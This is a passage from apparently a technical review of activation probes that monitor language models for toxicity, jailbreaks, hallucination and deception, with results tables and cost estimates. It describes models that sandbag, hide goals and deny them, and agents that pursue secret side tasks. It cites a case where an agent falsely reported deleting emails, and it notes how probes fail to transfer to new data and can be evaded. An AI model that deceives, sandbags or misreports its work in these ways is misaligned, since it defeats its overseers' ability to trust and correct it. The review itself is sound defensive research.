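However, the averaging network loses more than the order of the layers. It can only infer which layer a displacement came from using the vector itself, and it can't distinguish the question from the answer. If a 60-token text ends in a five-token answer, the other 55 tokens belong to the question. Their activations are identical for every candidate answer, because attention doesn't let later tokens affect earlier ones. These tokens dilute the average, while the LSTM processes the answer last and can give it more weight.

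A cleaner experiment would keep the tokens in place, put the layers in the same new order for every text, and retrain the LSTM. If its accuracy stayed about the same, the monitor would only need each layer to have a consistent position. If accuracy fell, the original order of the layers would matter in itself, at least for an LSTM.

### When vocabulary misleads

Toxicity is a good test of subtraction because toxic words often appear in harmless text, such as a quotation, and hateful text can avoid them altogether. Damirchi and colleagues trained monitors on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets from the web with toxicity ratings. They then tested them on more of the same data and on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech designed to defeat classifiers that rely on keywords. Each cell gives accuracy for the LSTM on raw activations, then for the LSTM on displacements:

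| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2% / 79.4% | 82.0% / 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.6% / 85.2% | 83.5% / 82.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.6% / 79.4% | 81.9% / 82.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.1% / 77.7% | 80.2% / 81.4% |

Subtraction always hurts on the familiar data, by 5.4 points on average. On ToxiGen it helps three of the four models, but the average gain is only 0.7 points, which is disappointing for a method meant to solve this problem. This pattern would be expected if subtraction removes some information about vocabulary, which is more useful on RealToxicityPrompts than on ToxiGen. Both LSTMs beat the linear probe on ToxiGen for every model, by as much as 19 points on Qwen3-32B, so most of the improvement must come from something the LSTMs share.

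### Following the reasoning token by token

Several other monitors that track a "trajectory" or "dynamics" follow the tokens and treat the layers as an unordered set, or use only one. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, offer especially long token trajectories. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tried to predict from the activations during that chain whether the final response would be harmful. Their probe scores 12 to 14 layers separately and combines the scores with learned weights:

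p(t) = σ( Σ α(l) · s(l,t) + c )

Here s(l,t) is the score from layer l after the model has processed everything up to token t, and α(l) is the weight of that layer. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the layers.

The values p(1), p(2), p(3), ... form a token trajectory. A random forest learns from features of this series, such as its slope, its largest fall from a peak, and how often it crosses its own average. The baseline is the last value of the series. Both use the same layers, so the trajectory features add information only from the tokens. Across seven models and several safety datasets, the baseline's AUROC was below 0.70 in 34 cases, and the trajectory features raised it by an average of 0.217 in those cases.

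Part of that gain may come from better labels. The probe learned from existing texts inserted into a fixed template, while the random forest learned from what the model went on to write. On the test prompts of WildGuardMix, the probe's main training source, the baseline averages 0.918 over the seven models, and the trajectory features raise this to 0.964. But when Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the models' own responses, it reached 0.960 without trajectory features.

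A simpler change, reading all the tokens instead of only the last, made a much bigger difference. Probes that kept the highest value of each internal feature over all tokens averaged 0.925, while probes that read only the last token averaged 0.720. The last-token scores also changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The choice of layer mattered far less. In a separate test on a 32-layer model, probes that pooled over tokens and read a single layer, from layer 8 to layer 24, all scored between 0.93 and 0.96.

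In the hardest cases, the chain of thought looked safe but the response was harmful. At a 5% false-positive rate, the baseline and the trajectory features each caught only about 40% of these cases, with no significant difference.

### Jailbreaks that emerge as the model writes

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also follows the tokens, but in the model's answer. Liu and colleagues found that at the end of a jailbreak prompt, the activations often resemble those of harmless prompts, then drift towards those of harmful requests as the model writes. In Llama 2 this drift took more than 37 tokens to become clear, while in Vicuna it began almost at once.

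At each of eight chosen layers, TrajGuard measures how far the current activation is from typical harmless and harmful instructions:

risk(l,t) = distance to harmless − distance to harmful

It smooths this number over the latest eight tokens, averages it over the eight layers, and smooths the result again. When the risk stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the language model itself reviews the text so far and decides whether to stop.

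On Vicuna, the share of successful attacks fell from 75% without a defence to 5%. How long the risk has to last makes a big difference:

| Tokens in a row above the threshold | Successful attacks | Added false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8.9 points |
| 3 | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 10% | 0.8 points |

These results depend heavily on the review step. Without it, the activation monitor raised the false alarm rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 points. TrajGuard is evidence for monitoring across tokens, since the risk often becomes visible only after the prompt has ended. Liu and colleagues average the eight layers without regard to order and don't compare them with one good layer, so the paper doesn't show whether using several layers helps or whether their order matters.

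### Entropy along the prompt

The logit lens makes another token trajectory possible. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, apply it at a single layer to every token of a prompt and compute the entropy of each prediction. They then ask whether entropy tends to rise or fall along the prompt. One measure is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of tokens:

τ = (pairs in which entropy rises − pairs in which it falls) / (all pairs)

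For entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, one pair rises and five fall, so τ is −0.67. A second measure, monotonicity, compares only neighbouring tokens. Two of the three neighbouring changes are downward, so downward monotonicity is 2/3.

The paper's test used harmful requests and ordinary prompts, with a layer about 69% of the way up each model. Harmful requests tended to have falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but rising entropy in Gemma. The table compares the two trend measures with average entropy, which ignores the order of the tokens, on one pair of datasets:

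| AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Monotonicity | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |

The order of the tokens clearly helps on Llama and Gemma. On Qwen, average entropy beats τ and does nearly as well as monotonicity. Depth matters only for choosing which layer to read. Across six pairs of datasets, τ on Gemma fell from 0.796 at the chosen layer to 0.458 at the last, but on Qwen it hardly changed. Nikolenko and colleagues score each layer separately and don't track how entropy changes from one layer to the next.

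The signal may also have little to do with harm. When they replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones written in the style of harmful requests, monotonicity's score averaged 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, worse than guessing. They conclude that monotonicity captures the structure of a prompt more than its meaning.

### Differential equations over tokens

The detector *HD-NDEs* (2025) measures change from one token to the next, usually at the last layer. It does not measure change through depth, although the paper cites the resemblance between a transformer's layers and the steps of a differential equation.

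The most consistent version keeps a summary z of the text and updates it as the activations move. In simplified form,

z(t+1) = z(t) + f(z(t)) · (h(t+1) − h(t))

where f is a neural network and the difference is between successive tokens at the same layer. This is a displacement method too, applied to a row of the grid where TaT starts from the columns.

Its purpose is to catch errors in the middle of a sentence. "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" end in the same words, so the activations of the last token may be almost identical. The paper tests this with pairs of true and false statements that differ by only a few words. The next table compares HD-NDEs with SAPLMA, which reads only the last token, on statements about companies:

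| Layer of Vicuna-13B | SAPLMA | HD-NDEs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.694 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 0.705 | 0.817 |
| 24 | 0.710 | 0.802 |
| 28 | 0.681 | 0.789 |
| Last | 0.682 | 0.798 |

HD-NDEs leads by 0.09 to 0.12 at every depth, so the gain comes from the tokens and hardly depends on the layer. A probe on the key token alone, the altered word, scored only 0.672 at the last layer, so using only that word isn't enough to get the gain. A probe that pools all the tokens might do better, and comparing it with HD-NDEs would show whether the differential equation is needed.

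The advantage mostly disappears when the true and false texts are easier to tell apart. The right and wrong answers in the paper's question-answering tests were deliberately chosen to have very different wording. On TruthfulQA with Vicuna-13B, SAPLMA scored 0.886 using only the last token, while the best version of HD-NDEs scored 0.895.

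## Do the gains survive new data?

A monitor in use has to detect lies, mistakes and attacks that differ from its training examples. If all-layer probes outperform single-layer probes only on familiar data, their advantage matters little. Deception is the hardest case, because a probe with a nearly perfect score on one kind of lie can be useless on another.

### From one kind of lie to another

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested a single-layer probe on replies by Llama-3.3-70B. Three of its datasets contain, respectively, role-played lies, reports that conceal insider trading, and deliberately wrong answers to test questions (sandbagging). A 2026 test reused these replies with five smaller open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the test trained a linear probe on one dataset, at a layer 27.5% of the way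 up the model, and used it to score the other two.

On held-out replies from their own dataset, the probes had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91. On the other datasets the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Transfer was worst from role-play to sandbagging, with an AUROC between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models. Reversing the scores would raise these figures to between 0.73 and 0.84, but an operator would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them. The difference in format may partly explain the poor transfer, since the role-play data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. When trained on sandbagging, even the smallest model's probe detected it almost perfectly, which suggests an easy shortcut in the data.

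The small models were also processing lies generated by another model. Every probe used the same relative depth, so probes at a different layer might have transferred better.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that such failures occur because different kinds of deception shift the activations in different directions. The paper used Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters to test whether a badly chosen layer explains the failures instead. If it did, moving the probe to a layer that suits the new lies should fix the problem.

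A simple model shows why that is hard to repair. Suppose that lies of a new kind move the activations a distance d along some direction, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe trained on older lies measures along another direction, at an angle θ to the first. Its AUROC on the new lies is then

AUROC = Φ(d · cos θ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With d = 2, the AUROC is 0.92 if the two directions coincide, 0.76 at 60° and 0.50 at a right angle. At 120° it is 0.24, a reversed ranking like the one from role-play to sandbagging.

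A linear probe on activations joined across layers adds up a score from each layer. If the directions that mark the old and new lies are at right angles in every layer, no layer's score helps detect the new lies, and neither does the sum. More layers can help if the directions line up better at some depths, but training on the old lies does not teach the probe to give those layers more weight.

Changing the training data looks more effective. In *Pressure-Testing*, probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on plain text performed far worse when the style of the text changed. Adding some styles to the training data brought the average AUROC on unseen styles back up to between 0.979 and 0.983. The paper also rules out the explanation that the probes only measure the model's uncertainty, since removing the part of the signal that tracks entropy changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

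Even on familiar lies, a single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more recovered the signal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* chooses which directions to use by splitting the activations into their main directions of variation and giving a language model the texts that score highest and lowest on each. The language model rates whether each direction seems to express deception in general or a quirk of the source data. Probing only the best-rated directions closed 78% of the gap to an ideal selection on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

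Probes can also fail on new kinds of honest text. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes stress tests of the probes published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. These probes often raised false alarms when a model was being sarcastic, playing a medieval peasant, or translating somebody else's lie. For reasons like these, *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), an earlier version of the paper by Natarajan and colleagues, advises organizations to build a separate probe for each threat they care about.

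### A large and varied training set

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train one detector on as many kinds of lie as they can collect. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts end in a reply that the model should know is false. These falsehoods mostly contradict something earlier in the transcript, so that the researchers don't have to find out what each model believes. In one family, an assistant answers a question truthfully or deceptively, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies yes or no. Whether yes or no is the lie depends on the first answer.

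They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, but most of the text is artificial, and almost none of it comes from the models they monitor.

All their probes read the same six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the way up, but they combine the activations in four ways:

- LinearEnsemble fits a logistic regression at each layer to a single token, the last of the reply, and averages the six probabilities.
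- MLPEnsemble does the same with a small neural network at each layer instead of a logistic regression.
- EFC (early-fusion covariance) reads every token of the last exchange. At each token it joins the six layers and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then uses the averages of such numbers over the tokens, and also their covariance, which records which numbers rise and fall together.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that reads the same tokens as a grid. In each of its four blocks, attention runs first along the tokens and then across the layers.

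On Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, these probes have about 25,000, 6.3 million, 3.2 million and 7.3 million parameters respectively.

The main test uses SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent carries out a task for a user and, in half of the runs, also pursues a hidden side task. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues insert the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and score two possible replies:

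contrast = score("No.") − score("Yes.")

Subtracting cancels whatever the two versions share, such as an unusual topic. The probe should give a high contrast from the first step of the side task, because "No" is a lie from that point on.

Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on the largest models. On the larger models, all four probes scored within 0.05 of one another, except on Moonshot's Kimi K3. There, EFC and the axial probe both reached 0.98, compared with 0.94 for MLPEnsemble and 0.89 for LinearEnsemble.

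The probes differ much more at a strict threshold. This table gives the share of side-task steps they caught on SHADE-Arena at a false-positive rate of 1%, for Kimi K3 and three Nemotron models from Nvidia, smallest first:

| Model | LinearEnsemble | MLPEnsemble | EFC | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 23.2% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
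| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |

On new data, the simplest probe is the best on Nemotron-3 Ultra and the worst on Kimi K3, which could not have been predicted from the training data. On held-out FIBS transcripts, EFC and the axial probe had AUROCs of at least 0.997 on both models and on Qwen3.5-397B, while the linear probes averaged 0.923 to 0.969 over the six layers. This lead carried over to new data on one model and reversed on another.

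The lead on Kimi K3 looks real. It appeared again in BashArena, a second set of agent tasks, where EFC and the axial probe scored 0.97 to 0.99 whichever of three questions followed each step, and the two ensembles scored 0.73 to 0.85. Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in context, while the other models drop theirs by default. That difference doesn't explain the lead, because EFC and the axial probe gained no advantage when Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning for the Nemotron models.

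The study has no single-layer baseline on the agent tasks, so it can't show whether six layers transfer better than one. Both ensembles also read only one token, so the lead over them on Kimi K3 could come from reading more tokens. The ensembles did best at the highest learning rate in the search, and the loss was still falling there, so a wider search would probably have improved them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes for each of the three largest models on between 3,000 and 152,980 transcripts, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at the top of that range.

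### Lies that the text can't reveal

A careful reader could spot the FIBS lies without looking inside the model, because they contradict the transcripts they appear in. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore added tests in which the same words are a lie from one model and the truth from another. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. The axial probe had to distinguish those denials from honest denials of goals the model didn't have. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five versions and only 0.63 on the worst.

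This result is better than the one Cooney and colleagues got with probes in a similar test. But the model's own output worked equally well. When the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully, the relative probability it gave to the two possible replies had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight versions, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

One of the eight models steers customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only if its instructions mark them as enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials of this goal to enterprise customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free customers. The model behaves normally with free customers, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in that role it may "believe" it doesn't have the goal. If so, adding layers wouldn't help the probe catch these denials.

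Two further tests compare the four probes. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models tend to answer falsely, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. In the other test, a hint pushes the model away from an answer it had given ten times out of ten. EFC and the axial probe consistently beat the ensembles on this test, though they again received more tokens as input.

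### A high AUROC with few cases caught

On BashArena, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the activation monitor EFC had an AUROC of 0.980, and Claude Haiku 5.5, reading the agent's actions as text, had 0.976. The difference was much larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where EFC caught 73% of the side-task steps and Haiku caught 35%. Hollinsworth and colleagues set both thresholds on the test data, so an operator who had to set them in advance might do worse.

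*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast. Its benchmark puts agents under pressure during everyday tasks, for example with a broken file or an order from a supposed authority, and checks whether they report their actions honestly. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted searches, deleted no emails, and told the user it had deleted all the eligible ones.

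To detect such reports, the researchers replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its layer 27. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models. Its recall depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-positive rate per turn | False claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

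With so few cases, the true recall at 2% could be anywhere from about 41% to 71%. The false-positive rates are also less strict than they look, because they apply to single turns, and runs in the benchmark last about 16 turns on average. If false alarms hit turns independently, the share of honest runs with at least one alarm at the 2% setting would be

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the real share of honest runs flagged lower. Even so, a reviewer who has to open every flagged run would see far more than 2% of the honest ones.

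The AgentDecept probe reads one layer, and Zhang and colleagues don't compare it with a probe that reads several. It also reads the activations of a model that is looking at Gemini's work, so it can detect a mismatch between the report and the record, but not what Gemini represented when it wrote the report.

### New answers to old questions

Hallucination datasets contain a less obvious trap. Researchers often sample several answers to each question, and if they split the answers at random between training and testing, the detector is tested on questions it has already seen. With ten answers per question and three quarters of them going into training, the chance that a question lands on both sides is

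1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

A detector can then do well by remembering which questions the model usually gets wrong.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect with three detectors. One was LOTUS, their own detector on nine middle layers. The others were ACT-ViT, which reads the whole grid of layers and tokens, and HARP, which reads only the last layer. In each cell below, the first AUROC is for questions that the detector had not seen in training, and the second is for a random split of the answers. All are for Qwen2.5-7B:

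| Dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.677 / 0.810 | 0.791 / 0.829 | 0.793 / 0.911 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.775 / 0.852 | 0.854 / 0.876 | 0.878 / 0.940 |
| TriviaQA | 0.888 / 0.925 | 0.928 / 0.936 | 0.917 / 0.941 |
| TyDiQA | 0.799 / 0.918 | 0.828 / 0.868 | 0.879 / 0.947 |

Every score rises when the training and test sets share questions, as they do when answers are split at random. The increase is as much as 0.133, and the ranking can change too. On Natural Questions, LOTUS and ACT-ViT are nearly tied on new questions, but LOTUS leads by 0.082 on the random split. On TyDiQA, HARP trails ACT-ViT on new questions but beats it on the random split. HARP's released code splits the answers at random, so published scores obtained that way are probably too high.

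Even on new questions, a detector can still benefit from having learned which kinds of question are difficult. To control for this, Sharma and colleagues also ran a test that compared answers only with other answers to the same question, where a detector that gives all ten answers the same score gets 0.5. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered HARP's score from 0.775 to 0.678, ACT-ViT's from 0.854 to 0.785, and LOTUS's from 0.878 to 0.821.

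On new questions overall, LOTUS beat HARP in all eight combinations of model and dataset and ACT-ViT in six. HARP relies on the last layer, so beating it is weak evidence that using more layers helps. Sharma and colleagues made a fairer comparison in the same paper by applying the same kind of classifier as LOTUS to 896 features from the best single layer. Averaged over two models and two datasets, the single-layer classifier's AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.868 for LOTUS. If they picked that layer by its test score, the comparison slightly favours the single-layer classifier, but using nine layers clearly added very little here.

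Reading nine layers still requires choosing which nine. LOTUS uses layers 15 to 23 on every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, layers 3 to 11 would have raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.894 to 0.916, and layers 7 to 15 would have raised it on TyDiQA from 0.825 to 0.856.

LOTUS transfers well to a new language model. The researchers ran both models on the same unlabelled answers, learned a linear map from one model's features to the other's, and reused the original classifier. Its AUROC was 0.018 to 0.060 below that of a detector trained on the new model's own labels. Without the map, the AUROC was as low as 0.444.

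LOTUS wasn't tested on a new dataset, and an unfamiliar question from TriviaQA still closely resembles the other questions in TriviaQA. On new datasets, CLAP and the LSTM from Damirchi and colleagues usually beat single-layer probes, but the single-layer probes were much smaller.

### Where the word stands in the sentence

A detector that relies on a shortcut can pass many tests until one removes the shortcut. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found such a shortcut in hallucination detectors for models that describe images. These models tend to name real objects early in a caption and invented ones later, so a word's position alone might reveal whether the object is in the image.

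The researchers tested this on captions that six models wrote for 5,000 images. A simple score, the word's position divided by the caption's length, had an average AUROC of 0.805, although it uses neither the image nor the meaning of the caption. The best of five detectors that use internal signals averaged 0.813. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the position score outperformed all five detectors.

To test whether the detectors depend on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before a word, which moved the word towards the start of the caption. Deletion also removes information, so in a second version they replaced those sentences with text that didn't depend on the image. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of position from the effect of content. For two attention-based detectors, position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the change in score.

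The way attention works probably explains this. One of these detectors adds up the attention from a word to the image. The shares of attention sum to 1, so as the caption grows, attention is spread over more words and the image's share tends to fall. The score then drifts towards "hallucination" whatever the caption describes. When the researchers used a prompt that made hallucinations occur earlier, detectors that depend on position fell almost to chance.

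A monitor that follows activations through every layer could learn the same shortcut, since position affects activations at all depths. Averaging over layers wouldn't cancel the error, because it would be the same at every layer. An easy check for any of the monitors discussed so far would be to report the score from position alone, or from length alone for whole answers.

### Attacks the monitor hasn't seen

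Tests of jailbreak monitors only partly cover new attacks. MTK's test is the strictest in this respect because MTK is never trained on jailbreaks, so every kind of attack in its evaluation was new to it. Its high scores are good evidence that a monitor using all layers can handle unfamiliar attacks, though a monitor using one good layer might have done as well.

Anthropic's all-layer probe still outperformed smaller probes on attacks by new red-teamers, and the full system performed well in live red-teaming. But new attackers may use familiar tricks, so testing on their attacks isn't quite the same as testing on a new type of attack.

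A direct test would leave one type of attack out of the training data, train a single-layer probe and an all-layer probe on the rest, and compare how many of the omitted attacks each probe catches at the same false-positive rate. Repeating this for every type would show whether the extra layers help detect new types of attack or only variations on old ones. The results would still apply only to attacks designed without the monitor in mind. Attackers can learn to evade activation monitors, and it is unsettled whether reading more layers prevents this.

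## What whole-depth monitoring costs

Monitoring a model requires extra arithmetic, moving and storing activations, collecting labels, and training the monitor, and it takes time to raise an alarm. Reading more layers affects some of these much more than others. A linear probe's arithmetic stays negligible even when it reads every layer, but saving all the activations it reads could take many terabytes a day.

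### The arithmetic for one model

A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, does about 15 billion operations per token. Each of its 28 layers produces an activation of 3,584 numbers. A linear probe on one layer has one weight for each of those numbers, so it needs 7,168 operations. A probe on all 28 layers has 100,352 weights and needs about 200,000 operations, which adds 0.0013% to the model's computation.

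Cunningham and colleagues make the same calculation for Gemma 3 27B. They assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096, and get 377,000 operations per token for the probe, compared with 8 billion for running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier. But the model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, according to its configuration on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The 46 layers match Hugging Face's listing for the older Gemma 2 27B. With the correct dimensions, the probe takes 667,000 operations per token. The separate classifier therefore takes about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe instead of 21,000 times, which hardly changes the argument.

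In Anthropic's cascade, the second classifier accounts for nearly all the monitoring computation, so the total depends mainly on how often the probe calls it. The whole system uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers. Anthropic had reported a 23% overhead for its first system of this kind. If the previous generation had about the same overhead, the new one adds roughly 0.8% to the computation needed to run the model.

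The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic. If a single-layer probe had to pass on 8% to catch the same attacks, the system's compute use would rise by almost half, far more than reading fewer layers would save. So if the extra layers do make the probe more accurate, reading them all could take less compute overall.

### A prediction at every layer

The logit lens takes much more compute. To turn one activation of Qwen2.5-7B into a full prediction, it multiplies the activation by a matrix with 545 million entries, which takes about 1.1 billion operations. Doing this at all 28 layers takes about 30 billion operations, twice as many as the model itself uses to process a token. A tuned lens's translators add another 0.7 billion operations and about 350 million parameters that have to fit in memory.

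A monitor can cut this cost by reading fewer layers or by scoring only part of the vocabulary:

| What the lens reads for each token | Operations | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, full vocabulary | 30.5 billion | 200% |
| Every fourth layer, full vocabulary | 7.6 billion | 50% |
| 28 layers, 1,000 candidate tokens | 200 million | 1.3% |
| 28 layers, 4 answer options | 0.8 million | 0.005% |

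Reading every fourth layer gives the settling depth only to within a few layers and can miss a brief reversal. Scoring only 1,000 candidates gives their probabilities relative to one another but not the entropy of the full prediction. If the monitor takes the candidates from the final prediction, it must store the token's activations until the last layer finishes, and it will miss a word that led in the middle layers and then fell out of the top 1,000. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the options are known in advance.

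Skipping tokens also reduces the computation. If only one token in 20 is a name, a date or a figure, reading just those with the full vocabulary takes about 10% as much computation as running the model.

### Measured times

Operation counts are a poor guide to running time, because a GPU also spends time fetching numbers and starting jobs. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a linear probe that uses the joined activations of every layer to predict from the prompt whether the model needs a tool. Collecting the activations and running the probe took 0.35 milliseconds on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 on Llama-3.3-70B. The probe for the larger model has about five times as many weights but took only about twice as long, so a large part of the time is probably overhead that doesn't grow with the probe's size.

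A delay of this size hardly matters if it happens once per prompt. But generating a token takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, according to the paper, so running the same code at every token could slow Llama-3.1-8B by 0.7% to 7%. A monitor that scores every token needs a more efficient implementation.

The gap between arithmetic and running time is larger for the LSTM that Damirchi and colleagues trained on displacements. On Llama-3.1-8B, the LSTM takes 32 steps per token and uses each of its 4.76 million weights about once per step. That is about 300 million operations, or 2% of the model's work. Yet the LSTM took 10.5 milliseconds, compared with 64.0 for the model, an overhead of 16%. This is probably because an LSTM has to finish one step before starting the next, while GPUs are fast when they can do many calculations at once.

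Damirchi and colleagues timed the simplest arrangement, in which the LSTM starts after the model has finished. They expect the overhead to become negligible if the LSTM runs inside the model and takes a step after each layer. That could work while the model is writing, because it then handles one token at a time, but it wouldn't work for prompts. A model reads all the tokens of a prompt together, one layer after another, while the LSTM needs the last layer of the first token before it can start on the second token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the LSTM would have to wait for the model to finish and then take 32,000 steps in a row.

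Even fairly elaborate probes use little memory compared with a separate guard model. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) tests probes that select among the tokens and layers of Llama-3.2-3B. The system needed 6.5 to 7.0 GB of GPU memory with a probe attached, and 8.0 to 22.8 GB with a separate guard model in front of it, depending on the guard's size.

### Getting the activations out

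At two bytes per number, the activations of Qwen2.5-7B take up about 7 kB per token for one layer and 200 kB for all 28. A linear probe doesn't have to save any of them. It can start with its constant b and add each layer's contribution as soon as that layer finishes:

s ← s + w(l) · h(l)

After the last layer, s equals the score of the joined probe, and the monitor has stored one number per token instead of 100,352. This also helps with very large models, whose layers may sit on different machines, because each machine only has to pass s to the next.

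Combining tokens can be just as economical. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe needs only two stored numbers for each of its attention heads, the weighted average so far (A) and the total weight so far (Z). When a token arrives with weight e and value v, the probe updates them:

Z ← Z + e

A ← A + (e/Z) · (v − A)

LOTUS and ACT-ViT both have to keep activations until the answer ends, because LOTUS uses percentiles over all the answer's tokens and ACT-ViT processes the whole grid of activations at once.

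Serving software isn't designed to expose a model's activations. To save time, it often records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it for every token. An ordinary Python hook, which runs extra code at a chosen layer, can force the software back into a slower mode. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, avoid this by copying activations to a separate buffer on the GPU, which the CPU empties in the background. Their tool, DMI-Lib, slowed batch jobs by 0.4% to 6.8% and live serving by about 6% on average.

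The connection between the GPU and the main processor limits how much DMI-Lib can export. If activations arrive faster than the connection can carry them, the operator has to slow the model down or leave some requests unrecorded. Leaving requests unrecorded creates gaps in a safety monitor's coverage when traffic is heavy.

Yu and colleagues also found that fast attention code never writes the attention scores to memory, so exporting them would mean changing that code. This is a practical obstacle for the ICR Probe and the drift score in D²HScore, which both need attention scores. Copying the residual stream is much easier and, in a test on Qwen3-0.6B, left the model's output bit-for-bit identical.

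vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine, originally had no support for reading activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in that saves or changes them at selected layers, and *vllm lens* introduces a tool for models that run on many GPUs. Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has had its own extraction feature, which Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains. It builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models use activations from several layers of the large model, so vLLM already had a way to deliver them. The extraction feature adds a dummy draft model that makes no guesses and simply stores what it receives in vLLM's cache.

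Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 MB of activations for a text of 8,000 tokens. All 36 layers would produce 2.4 GB. These activations share GPU memory with the model's cache, which holds what attention needs from earlier tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, that cache takes about 57 kB per token. Storing one layer's activations as well would cut the number of tokens that fit by about a tenth, and storing all 28 layers' would cut it by more than three quarters.

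The vLLM feature isn't ready for live monitoring. It saves activations for the prompt but not for the answer, and its first version holds up other work while it writes to disk. vLLM's documentation page *extract hidden states* describes the feature as useful for training draft models, distillation and offline analysis. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, a benchmark by the developers of DMI-Lib, found that the vLLM feature slowed the reading of prompts by 20% with one request at a time and by 42% with 32 at once. DMI-Lib slowed it by 14% and 3%, even though it exported many more kinds of data. These results suggest that much of the overhead comes from the software rather than the number of layers, though an independent comparison would be more convincing.

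### Storage and training

DMI-Lib processed about 24,000 prompt tokens per second in that benchmark. At that speed, saving every layer of Qwen2.5-7B would produce 17 TB an hour, compared with 0.6 TB for one layer.

Studying even some of a model's layers can take a lot of storage and time. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) follows activations from token to token at selected layers. The project's files take up about 3 TB, and generating the texts while saving activations took between several weeks and several months.

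Compressing the grid of layers and tokens helps a good deal. Sharma and colleagues compared how much data three hallucination detectors store for the roughly 100,000 TriviaQA answers of one language model. The ranges cover two models:

| Detector | Data stored |
|---|---|
| HARP (last layer, recomputed when needed) | None |
| LOTUS (nine layers, summarized over tokens) | 28.6–32.7 GB |
| ACT-ViT (eight layer groups, 20 tokens) | 106–122 GB |
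| ACT-ViT (eight layer groups, 100 tokens) | 532–608 GB |

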